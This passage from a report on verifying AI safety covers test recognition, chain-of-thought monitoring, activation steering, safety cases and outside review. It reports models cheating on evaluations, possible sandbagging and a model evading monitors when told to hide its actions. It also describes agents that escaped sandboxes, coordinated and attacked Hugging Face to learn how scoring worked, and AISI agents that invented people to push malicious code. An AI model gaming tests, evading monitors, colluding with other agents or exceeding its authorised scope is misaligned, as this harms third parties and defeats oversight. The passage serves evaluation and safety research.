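Correlations are much weaker evidence. When Apollo pooled GPT-5's results across test environments, samples in which the model voiced awareness of being tested contained fewer covert actions. The pattern disappeared within individual environments. One environment might look artificial and give the model little reason to deceive, while another looks real and gives it a strong reason. Awareness and honesty would then be correlated overall, even if neither affected the other. Apollo withdrew its earlier claim that the correlation was clear evidence that GPT-5 behaved well because it thought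 it was being tested.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may do things to simulated systems that it would not do to real ones. The UK AI Security Institute could not rule out this explanation for Astra's attacks on targets outside its assignment during exercises. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as simulated, the exercises overstate the danger. The institute also notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope. A coding agent that mistook a live customer database for a practice copy could likewise do permanent damage.

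### When the model games the test

A model can also spoil a test by finding a way to score well without doing the task. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, encountered this when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

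METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

None of the three ways to handle cheating is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model for a different skill. Discarding it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust, so it used the general trend in AI capabilities and other scores that OpenAI supplied to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

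A model can cheat without believing that it is in a safety test, and METR notes that the wording of a task can affect how often models cheat. Cheating affects verification much as test recognition does, because the score no longer measures what the tester intended. Suppose a tester reads an agent's own log to check whether the agent has stopped. The agent could pass by writing "stopped" in the log and carrying on. The tester should therefore record commands somewhere the agent can't reach, such as at the permission gate.

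Models could also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz suspects this in GPT-6.2 Astra because some biology scores fell slightly while one outside evaluator found large improvements. The evidence is weak because different evaluators use different tests, and a model that refuses dangerous questions also scores lower.

### More realistic tests

The most obvious remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real work. Souly and colleagues started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's commands. Petri's simulations could include suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake output, so the researchers studied how Claude Code communicates with Anthropic's servers and built a simulation that copied Claude Code's tools and pattern of requests.

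To check the result, the researchers took records of their institute's use of Claude Code, summarised the tasks and reran them in the simulation. They then showed models one real and one simulated record and asked which was more likely to come from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the new simulation with the original Petri, it picked Petri as more test-like 74% of the time.

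This worked for ordinary coding tasks. In the institute's scenarios for testing whether models would sabotage safety research, all the models compared could still tell a test from real use, and their explanations often mentioned how sensitive the situation was. When they could reason first, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned a possible test without prompting in 17.1% of these cases, and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models, but they acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

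If a model's output shows suspicion that it is being tested, Petri can rewind the conversation and try another approach. This helps to find a version that the model treats as real, but it could also select versions in which the model's suspicion remains but doesn't appear in its output. Souly and colleagues expect this effect to be minor for current models, and report results for all versions of a conversation as well as for the last one.

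Anthropic tried two other improvements to Petri on ten models. It added a classifier that assesses how realistic a scenario looks, and it rewrote implausible scenarios by hand. Both reduced the models' awareness of being tested. But Anthropic counted only the awareness that judges could see in the transcripts, so part of the reduction might reflect models that still suspected a test but no longer said so.

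OpenAI's replays of its employees' coding tasks begin with real work rather than invented tasks. To check their realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of records, one real and one in which Astra worked with simulated tools. Sol mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time; a perfect simulation would reach 50%. However, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Realistic tasks reduce this problem, but they contain few of the rare situations that a safety test needs to cover.

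### Reading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, often shows whether it suspects a test. Evaluators can set aside the runs in which it does or, as with o3, edit the reasoning and see what changes. The reasoning can also help them tell a deliberate evasion from an honest mistake. How much an observer can learn from it is part of a model's monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

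The chain of thought is informative only while models are under little pressure to disguise it. If a developer penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, the model might learn to stop writing this and still cheat. METR therefore credits OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought.

Even so, Astra's chain of thought is less revealing than Sol's. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that leaves out evidence a monitor would need. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra can solve competition maths problems that correspond to a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. On tests that required a particular style or content there, it complied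 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 at a similar length.

When testers instructed Astra to hide what it was doing, it evaded some monitors, and OpenAI concluded that its monitoring probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Because Astra was following instructions, these tests measure what it can do more than what it tends to do. Monitors with access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning are much harder to evade, and OpenAI found that Astra's actions alone were more revealing than Sol's. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text; if it cannot, complicated misbehaviour would be easier to detect. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review, calls that claim unjustified.

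Chain-of-thought monitoring leaves a gap in the stop-signal example, because an agent needs hardly any reasoning to decide to issue one more command after a stop signal. In Biyani and colleagues' shutdown tests, models often gave no reason when they failed to stop. A monitor can still see that such an agent carried on. The gap matters most when an agent does stop, since a short or empty chain of thought doesn't show whether it stopped because it suspected a test.

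### Probing and altering activations

Researchers can also look inside the network for signs that it recognises a test. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. To build a probe, researchers run the model on matched prompts, some resembling tests and others real use, and find a direction *v* in which the two groups of activations differ. If *h* is the list of activations for a new input and *v* has length 1, the dot product *h* · *v* measures how strongly the input resembles a test by this standard.

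They can then remove that signal and let the model continue. One way is to replace *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

In a model with only two activations, where *h* = (2, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the signal is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2*v* from *h* gives *h*′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has a signal of zero. Real models have thousands of activations at each step, and researchers may weaken a signal instead of removing it. Changing activations this way is called steering.

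Researchers using probes have found that models sometimes recognise a test without saying so. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5% in its model Mythos Preview, compared with 0.8% for spoken awareness. Another Anthropic method, which turns activations into written descriptions, found signs of awareness 16% of the time in a case where the model never mentioned being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open Weights* reports that in several families of openly available models, awareness measured by probes increases with model size along a power law. If that holds for frontier models, the problem will grow as developers build larger ones.

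Steering has produced the most informative results. When Anthropic suppressed signals related to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests much less and, in some cases, misbehaved more. But it remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement over them, and the rest appeared to be real. Anthropic suspected that the mechanism was harmless and that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. That would still be a problem for verification, because the model gets no such reminder during ordinary work. When Anthropic later suppressed similar signals in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

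Steering results are also uncertain. One of the signals that strengthened during Sonnet 4.5's training represented "fake or suspicious content", but an agent also needs some suspicion outside tests, for example to reject a forged stop order. If suppressing the signal removes general caution, some of the extra misbehaviour may be unrelated to test recognition. A model may also represent test recognition in several ways, so suppressing one may leave the others intact.

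A developer could still use the technique on the coding agent by repeating the stop test with the signal suppressed. If the failure rate stayed the same, recognition would be a less likely explanation for the earlier passes. In the Bayesian example, reducing recognition from half of the tests to a tenth would lower a passing agent's chance of being uncontrollable from 6% to 3%. That would be useful supporting evidence of control, but nobody can yet conclude from a model's activations alone that it will stop. Outside evaluators also need access to the model's internals to try the technique.

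### Two readings of Astra's scores

OpenAI interprets its results as evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In the replay of coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol. The reduction was about 57% once OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model voiced awareness of being tested, whereas one might expect the difference to shrink if test recognition explained it. OpenAI also found that reasoning about grading and monitoring was almost as common in real use as in the replay, which suggests that the replay was not especially easy to recognise as a test.

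Critics reply that a model good at recognising tests would produce the same scores. Removing the tasks in which a model says it is being tested leaves in those where it recognises the test without saying so. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading over time, so a new model that only matches its predecessor's scores is a sign of regression. The drop in flags might also come partly from Astra writing less down, because OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less than Sol's. This probably matters less for the most serious flags, which cover actions such as deleting data or disabling monitoring, because those actions tend to show in the commands themselves.

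The replay gives a rough estimate of how much silent recognition the critics' argument requires. If Astra were really no better than Sol, recognition would have had to prevent more than half of the serious flags Astra would otherwise have received. For that, Astra would only have to become suspicious in the few dozen tasks that offered a real temptation, which are also the tasks most likely to look like tests. Recognising more than half of all the replayed tasks would be much harder, given how much trouble Sol had picking out the real records.

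The improvement was also much larger in artificial tests than in the replay. In one artificial test, OpenAI showed agents a simulated message board that encouraged them to misbehave. Sol followed the board's instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. Test recognition could explain this pattern, since artificial tests are easier to spot. Successful training against the particular failures that these tests measure could also explain it, and OpenAI acknowledges that it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during Astra's training. On balance, the replay is moderate evidence that Astra behaves better in ordinary coding work, and the perfect scores in artificial tests add much less evidence.

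Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR found some reassurance in the fact that OpenAI detected and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR warned that it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. Taken alone, this reasoning would make every result worrying, whether or not faults were visible. It is more useful as a reason to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the model being unaware of the test. Steering can supply some of this evidence, as can drills during real work. For the narrower task of halting an agent, the permission gate requires neither steering nor drills.

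## Safety cases and outside review

A developer may have a proof about its permission gate, a few thousand clean trials and some probe results, and still not know whether they justify deploying the agent. Developers in several older industries address that question with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer writes the case and someone else assesses it. AI companies have begun to publish similar documents and let outsiders review them, and the reviewers have been less confident than the companies.

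### Claim, argument and evidence

The claim in a safety case names the system, the setting and the period in which it is supposed to be safe. The evidence consists of things like test results, proofs and maintenance records. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, and a list of test scores doesn't supply it. For instance, if a coding agent obeys the stop signal in 3,000 trials, the argument has to include reasons why those trials resemble the database migrations customers will ask for.

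In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues worked out how to apply the method to AI. They note that six UK industries use it, and that the British nuclear regulator publishes the principles it uses to assess safety. In their version, the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period is below a threshold, such as 0.1%, and must make the case again when the period ends.

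That threshold applies to only one developer and one period. If ten developers each renewed their cases every year for ten years, and ran an independent 0.1% risk each time, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for more extreme outcomes.

To build the case, the developer describes everything it proposes to deploy, including the people and ordinary software around the models. It breaks "catastrophe" down into specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers, and justifies its assumptions about the deployment setting. Then it argues that the system's parts are unlikely to cause any of those outcomes, either individually or in combination. Combinations are easy to overlook. For example, a company might bar its coding agent from approving its own changes but not stop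 two copies from approving each other's.

### Why inability arguments expire

The simplest reason to think a system is safe is that it can't do the harm, which Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument. To make one, a red team (testers who look for ways to cause harm) lists strategies that a user or the model might follow if nothing restrained them. The team then designs proxy tasks that any model capable of those strategies could also do. The developer trains the model on these tasks, for example with human demonstrations, and tests it. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability, because training should have made up for any lack of practice or effort. The argument also requires the red team to be about as inventive as the users and the model will be later.

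Suppose the developer of the coding agent argues that the agent couldn't bypass the permission gate even if someone left a usable password exposed. The red team plants passwords in 50 practice networks, and the agent fails to exploit any of them. By the rule of three, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. Six months later the developer switches to a better model, which succeeds in 30 of the 50. The inability argument no longer holds, even though the gate and the networks are unchanged. It could also have failed without a new model, if someone had found a better way to combine the old one with other software.

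Clymer and colleagues describe three other kinds of argument. In a control argument, the model could cause the harm without safeguards, but the safeguards prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the model could cause the harm but won't, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend. In a deference argument, AI advisers judge that other AI systems are safe, and the developer has separately shown that these advisers are at least as credible as human experts.

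In 2024 Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness and eventually on deference. The evidence for the later arguments is harder to obtain. Besides dealing with rare inputs and unrepresentative tests, a developer who relies on trustworthiness has to rule out that the model is behaving well only while it waits for a better opportunity to misbehave. They thought this would probably require fundamental advances in research. Models have since become better at recognising tests, which has not made it any easier.

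### A safety case for the stop signal

Suppose a company wants to use the coding agent for database moves over the next six months, with a permission gate in place. It claims that the agent will break the stop rule in at most one in a million tasks in which someone sends the signal. The case could rest on these supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Kind of argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| After a stop signal, the gate passes only commands on the shutdown list | Control | Machine-checked proof |
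| The signal reaches the gate | Control | Drills during real work |
| Commands on the shutdown list do only what their descriptions state | Control | Separate verification of each command |
| The agent has no way round the gate | Control | Audits of passwords and network rules |
| If a way round does exist, the agent will not use it | Trustworthiness | Behavioural tests |

The claim that the agent cannot bypass the gate is the weakest, because the proof only assumes it and one hasty change by an administrator can make it false. The behavioural claim is a backup in case this one is false.

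Suppose the agent can reach a stray password in one task in 1,000, and uses it after a stop signal in one in 100 of those tasks. The rule would fail in one task in 100,000 by this route alone, ten times the target. If the signal also failed to arrive once in ten million tasks, the overall failure rate would rise by only 1%. The company would gain almost nothing from a more reliable network connection, and even less from a more elaborate proof.

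It could bring the risk from this route down to the target by reducing stray passwords to one task in 10,000, or by showing that the agent uses a stray password at most once in 1,000 opportunities. Showing that would take about 3,000 trials in which the agent never uses the password, and the agent would have to believe the password was real in every trial. The audit is tedious, but its result doesn't depend on what the agent suspects.

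### Finding the dangers nobody listed

A safety case can omit the most important danger even if every step in it is sound. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that assessors would focus on how a system might fail. Clymer and colleagues recommend using both. Outside experts would write the risk case, with at least as much effort as goes into the safety case, and the assessor would hear both sides as in a trial.

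Hazard analysis gives the writers of a risk case a procedure to follow. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is well established in safety-critical industries. Traditional methods work best when an accident comes from a broken component. STPA treats an accident as a failure to keep the whole system within safe limits, which can happen even when every component behaves as intended. Barrett and colleagues call any such failure a loss of control. In AI safety, the term usually has the much narrower meaning of AI systems operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it.

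The analyst begins with the losses to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them. For the coding agent, one loss is the destruction of customer records, and one hazardous state is the agent deleting a table that has no backup. The analyst then maps who controls what and what information comes back. The operator sends the stop signal to the gate, the gate restrains the agent, and the agent's log shows the operator what is going on. Next the analyst considers each control action and how it could be unsafe. STPA has four standard headings for this, which for the stop signal give:

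| How the stop signal can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody sends it when it is needed | The log shows normal progress while the agent deletes the wrong table |
| Somebody sends it when stopping does harm | The agent has removed the old table but not yet installed the new one |
| It comes at the wrong time | The operator notices the mistake after the last copy has gone |
| It doesn't last long enough | A manager lets the agent resume before anyone has found the cause |

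Finally, the analyst looks for causes in each part of the loop. Barrett and colleagues provide AI-specific prompts for this step, covering how the controller makes decisions, its model of the process it controls, the process itself, and the sensors, actuators and delays in between.

A delay can cause a loss even when every component works as specified. Suppose the agent updates its log every five minutes, the operator reads each update at once, and the gate stops the agent within a second of the signal. If the agent can delete the customer table in two minutes, the records may be gone before the operator knows anything is wrong, though the proof about the gate still holds. This is Wiener's point about feedback. The system needs a different design, such as a gate that holds every deletion until the operator approves it.

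Barrett and colleagues studied only a simple arrangement with a single controller. They left out alignment, systems with several agents, and systems that change their own training. They consider it an open question whether the method would work for AI at or above human level. STPA can expose gaps in a safety case, but because it lists dangers without probabilities, it can't show that the remaining risk is below 0.1%.

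### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in publishing this kind of argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's early argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page successor, *Risk Report* (2026), which covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

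The case on misalignment has eight main claims, which use several of the kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues describe. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong capabilities for acting covertly, which is an inability argument. It considered the expected harm to be low both from known misalignment and from severe misalignment that it had not found but that would appear only in certain contexts. It thought its safeguards were likely to prevent a catastrophe from either. It thought hidden misalignment that pervaded a model's behaviour was very unlikely to exist, but that if it did, the safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also claimed that it had considered enough threats and that the risk of somebody deliberately engineering misalignment was low.

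Much therefore depends on the claim that the models are not severely and pervasively misaligned. Anthropic supported it with four lines of evidence: experience with its earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. Anthropic says two of the four show only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four lines can support a stronger conclusion, but how much stronger depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

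Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 10%, and each of four lines of evidence is three times as likely to look reassuring when there is no misalignment as when there is. If all four look reassuring, the chance falls to about 0.14% if they are independent, but only to about 3.6% if they are the same evidence in four forms. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since a tester who can't detect misalignment in the current models may well have missed it in the earlier ones too.

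Anthropic acknowledged that it could be wrong in several ways. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, or recognise tests more often, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. Deferring to that review would be circular, because Claude's judgement on the matter is worth relying on only if somebody has already shown that Claude is trustworthy. Claude could still point out errors that people can check.

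### METR's review of the misalignment case

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason, however, was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

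These judgements are consistent, because a reviewer can think a model would be unable to complete a catastrophic plan and still not know whether it would attempt one. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR accepted an inability argument and found the control and trustworthiness arguments too weak to replace it.

METR's agreement probably won't last long, because it applies to the models of July 2026 and inability arguments stop holding as models improve. The case for a sufficiently capable successor would have to rest mainly on safeguards and evidence of alignment, and METR doubted that these could support it. If Anthropic's methods can't detect a higher risk, the company might also not know when a model has become that capable.

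METR had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company can have good reasons for each redaction and still leave readers of the public version too confident.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could assess whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but they couldn't check the evidence against Anthropic's records. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

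METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the section on AI speeding up its own development. METR had much more information for this review, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

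Safety cases also need checking after someone has accepted them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed a gap in the classifiers that Anthropic uses against chemical and biological misuse. The gap had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it, and the company retrospectively revised one of its risk ratings. Any safety argument that relied on those classifiers had been unsound during that time. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors monitor a system continuously and revoke its certificate when evidence undermines its safety case.

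### Reviewing whole companies

A review of one model at its release can miss models that the company is already using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed companies instead. The pilot examined the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, between 16 February and 16 March. METR had access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them.

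Its main conclusion, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises it, was that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a "rogue deployment", and plausibly had a motive to. In a rogue deployment, a group of agents keeps working on its own without anyone knowing. METR meant only a "minimal" one. It did not conclude that a rogue deployment had happened, or that one would be large or hard to shut down.

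For the stop-signal case, reviewing a company is also more useful than reviewing its model, because tests of the model can't show how many passwords the company's agents hold, whether anyone reads the logs or how often an administrator bypasses the gate. These can change at any time, even when no release is due. A periodic review can catch such changes, but its findings go out of date quickly. METR's findings were about two months old by the time outsiders could read them.

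### What outside reviewers get

An evaluator with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs, which is enough to run trials of the stop signal. White-box access adds the model's weights and activations, which probes and steering require. Charnock and colleagues (2026) proposed levels for describing such access. To judge a company's safeguards, an evaluator also needs documents, incident records and interviews with staff.

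Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR would get most of this. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. METR's position changed considerably within a few weeks:

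| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact |
| Automated research review, 5 November | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |
| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |

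METR began the misalignment review before the new arrangement, so the terms announced in October did not apply to it. Under those terms, METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators get less access. Reuters reports that Anthropic plans three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. This tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The top tier adds employee-like access.

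OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), in which it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The right to publish is less useful when the most informative numbers are confidential. METR also studied how quickly Anthropic's AI development is accelerating, using staff interviews and internal data supplied over about 11 weeks. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. Eleven weeks is also long for testing before release, since Apollo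 had only a short time with GPT-6 Astra.

Testing costs money as well as time. If each trial of the coding agent used a dollar's worth of computing, the three million clean trials for the stop-signal target would cost three million dollars. METR avoids much of this cost because companies give it free tokens, the units of text they normally charge for. Without them, METR would need a much larger budget or have to run smaller tests.

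### Whether these reviewers are independent

Free tokens are part of a wider objection. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a bank examiner, the comparison Anthropic has used. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which are those companies' main product. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

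Anthropic agrees that evaluators need to be independent and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that evaluators with access to this material can report their conclusions to everyone else. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for the work. It has evaluated some models, including several from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, without their developers' involvement.

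METR's record is better evidence than either statement. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It later published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, along with an account of how its two reviews differed. In October, it wrote "far from adequate" in a review that Anthropic could have suppressed. A reviewer anxious to please would be unlikely to have written the May finding or the October criticism. However, METR still agreed with Anthropic in both autumn reviews that the risk was low, and outsiders can't fully check that judgement because it draws on private evidence.

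The record does not resolve the concern that there are too few reviewers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the access but argued that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would leave some things unreviewed. The record also does not resolve the concern that companies can revoke access. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open during the talks. The companies also choose their reviewers. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh finding may soften it even if no one has made a threat, and only an outside authority, such as a law, could remove that pressure.

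Even a completely independent reviewer would have to rely on judgement to assess Anthropic's claim that hidden misalignment is very unlikely, because there are no accepted rules to check it against, as there are in financial auditing. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not agreed on a way to test whether more capable AI systems would try to escape people's control, and that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests only show that training taught the models to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants companies to make the underlying evidence public.

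A reviewer's ties matter more because there are no standards, which leaves readers with little else to judge a review by. Those ties matter less for the stop-signal case, where any reviewer, friendly or hostile, could run the same proof checker, search for the same stray passwords and count the same failures in unannounced drills.

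## Failures during testing and internal use

Most checks on an AI model take place shortly before the developer releases it outside the company. By then the model has already acted on real computers. Developers train and test agents by having them carry out tasks with working tools, and often use them on the company's own software. Agents can cause damage at any of these stages, and a model that the company doesn't plan to release may never undergo a release check. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all reported that agents had attacked or misused outside systems during tests.

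### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI ran the test without many of its products' safeguards to find the limits of what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had no plans to release this model, so a check at release would not have covered it.

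The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet through a shared service that OpenAI provided for installing software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside study by METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

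Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords to its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the agents altered its public models or datasets. Other agents later took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had got the text.

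Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. One agent paused because it thought the next step was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". If a tester had run that agent alone, the pause might have counted as a success. Testing agents one at a time therefore can't show how they behave once they influence each other.

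### Warnings that didn't stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and unauthorized internet access during training. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym, but they advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down the shared service, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

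OpenAI's monitoring had worked to some extent, but the company says the leaders responsible for the July response, who could have stopped the test, didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. So they let the agents resume before anyone had found the full cause, which is one of the dangers identified in the hazard analysis of the stop signal.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its research systems. A day later, the two companies found that passwords the agents had collected matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

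Even then, stopping the models took time. OpenAI began ending the active runs on 19 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. Six days later it found another version still running. Unlike stopping a single coding agent, stopping a model requires an accurate list of every place where it runs.

### Accidents at other organisations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an accident in the same month, although its agents didn't need to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer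 refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. The error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also went beyond what they were allowed to do in runs where they had what they needed. The institute ended every run within an hour of its first alert, but by then the activity had gone on for about three days.

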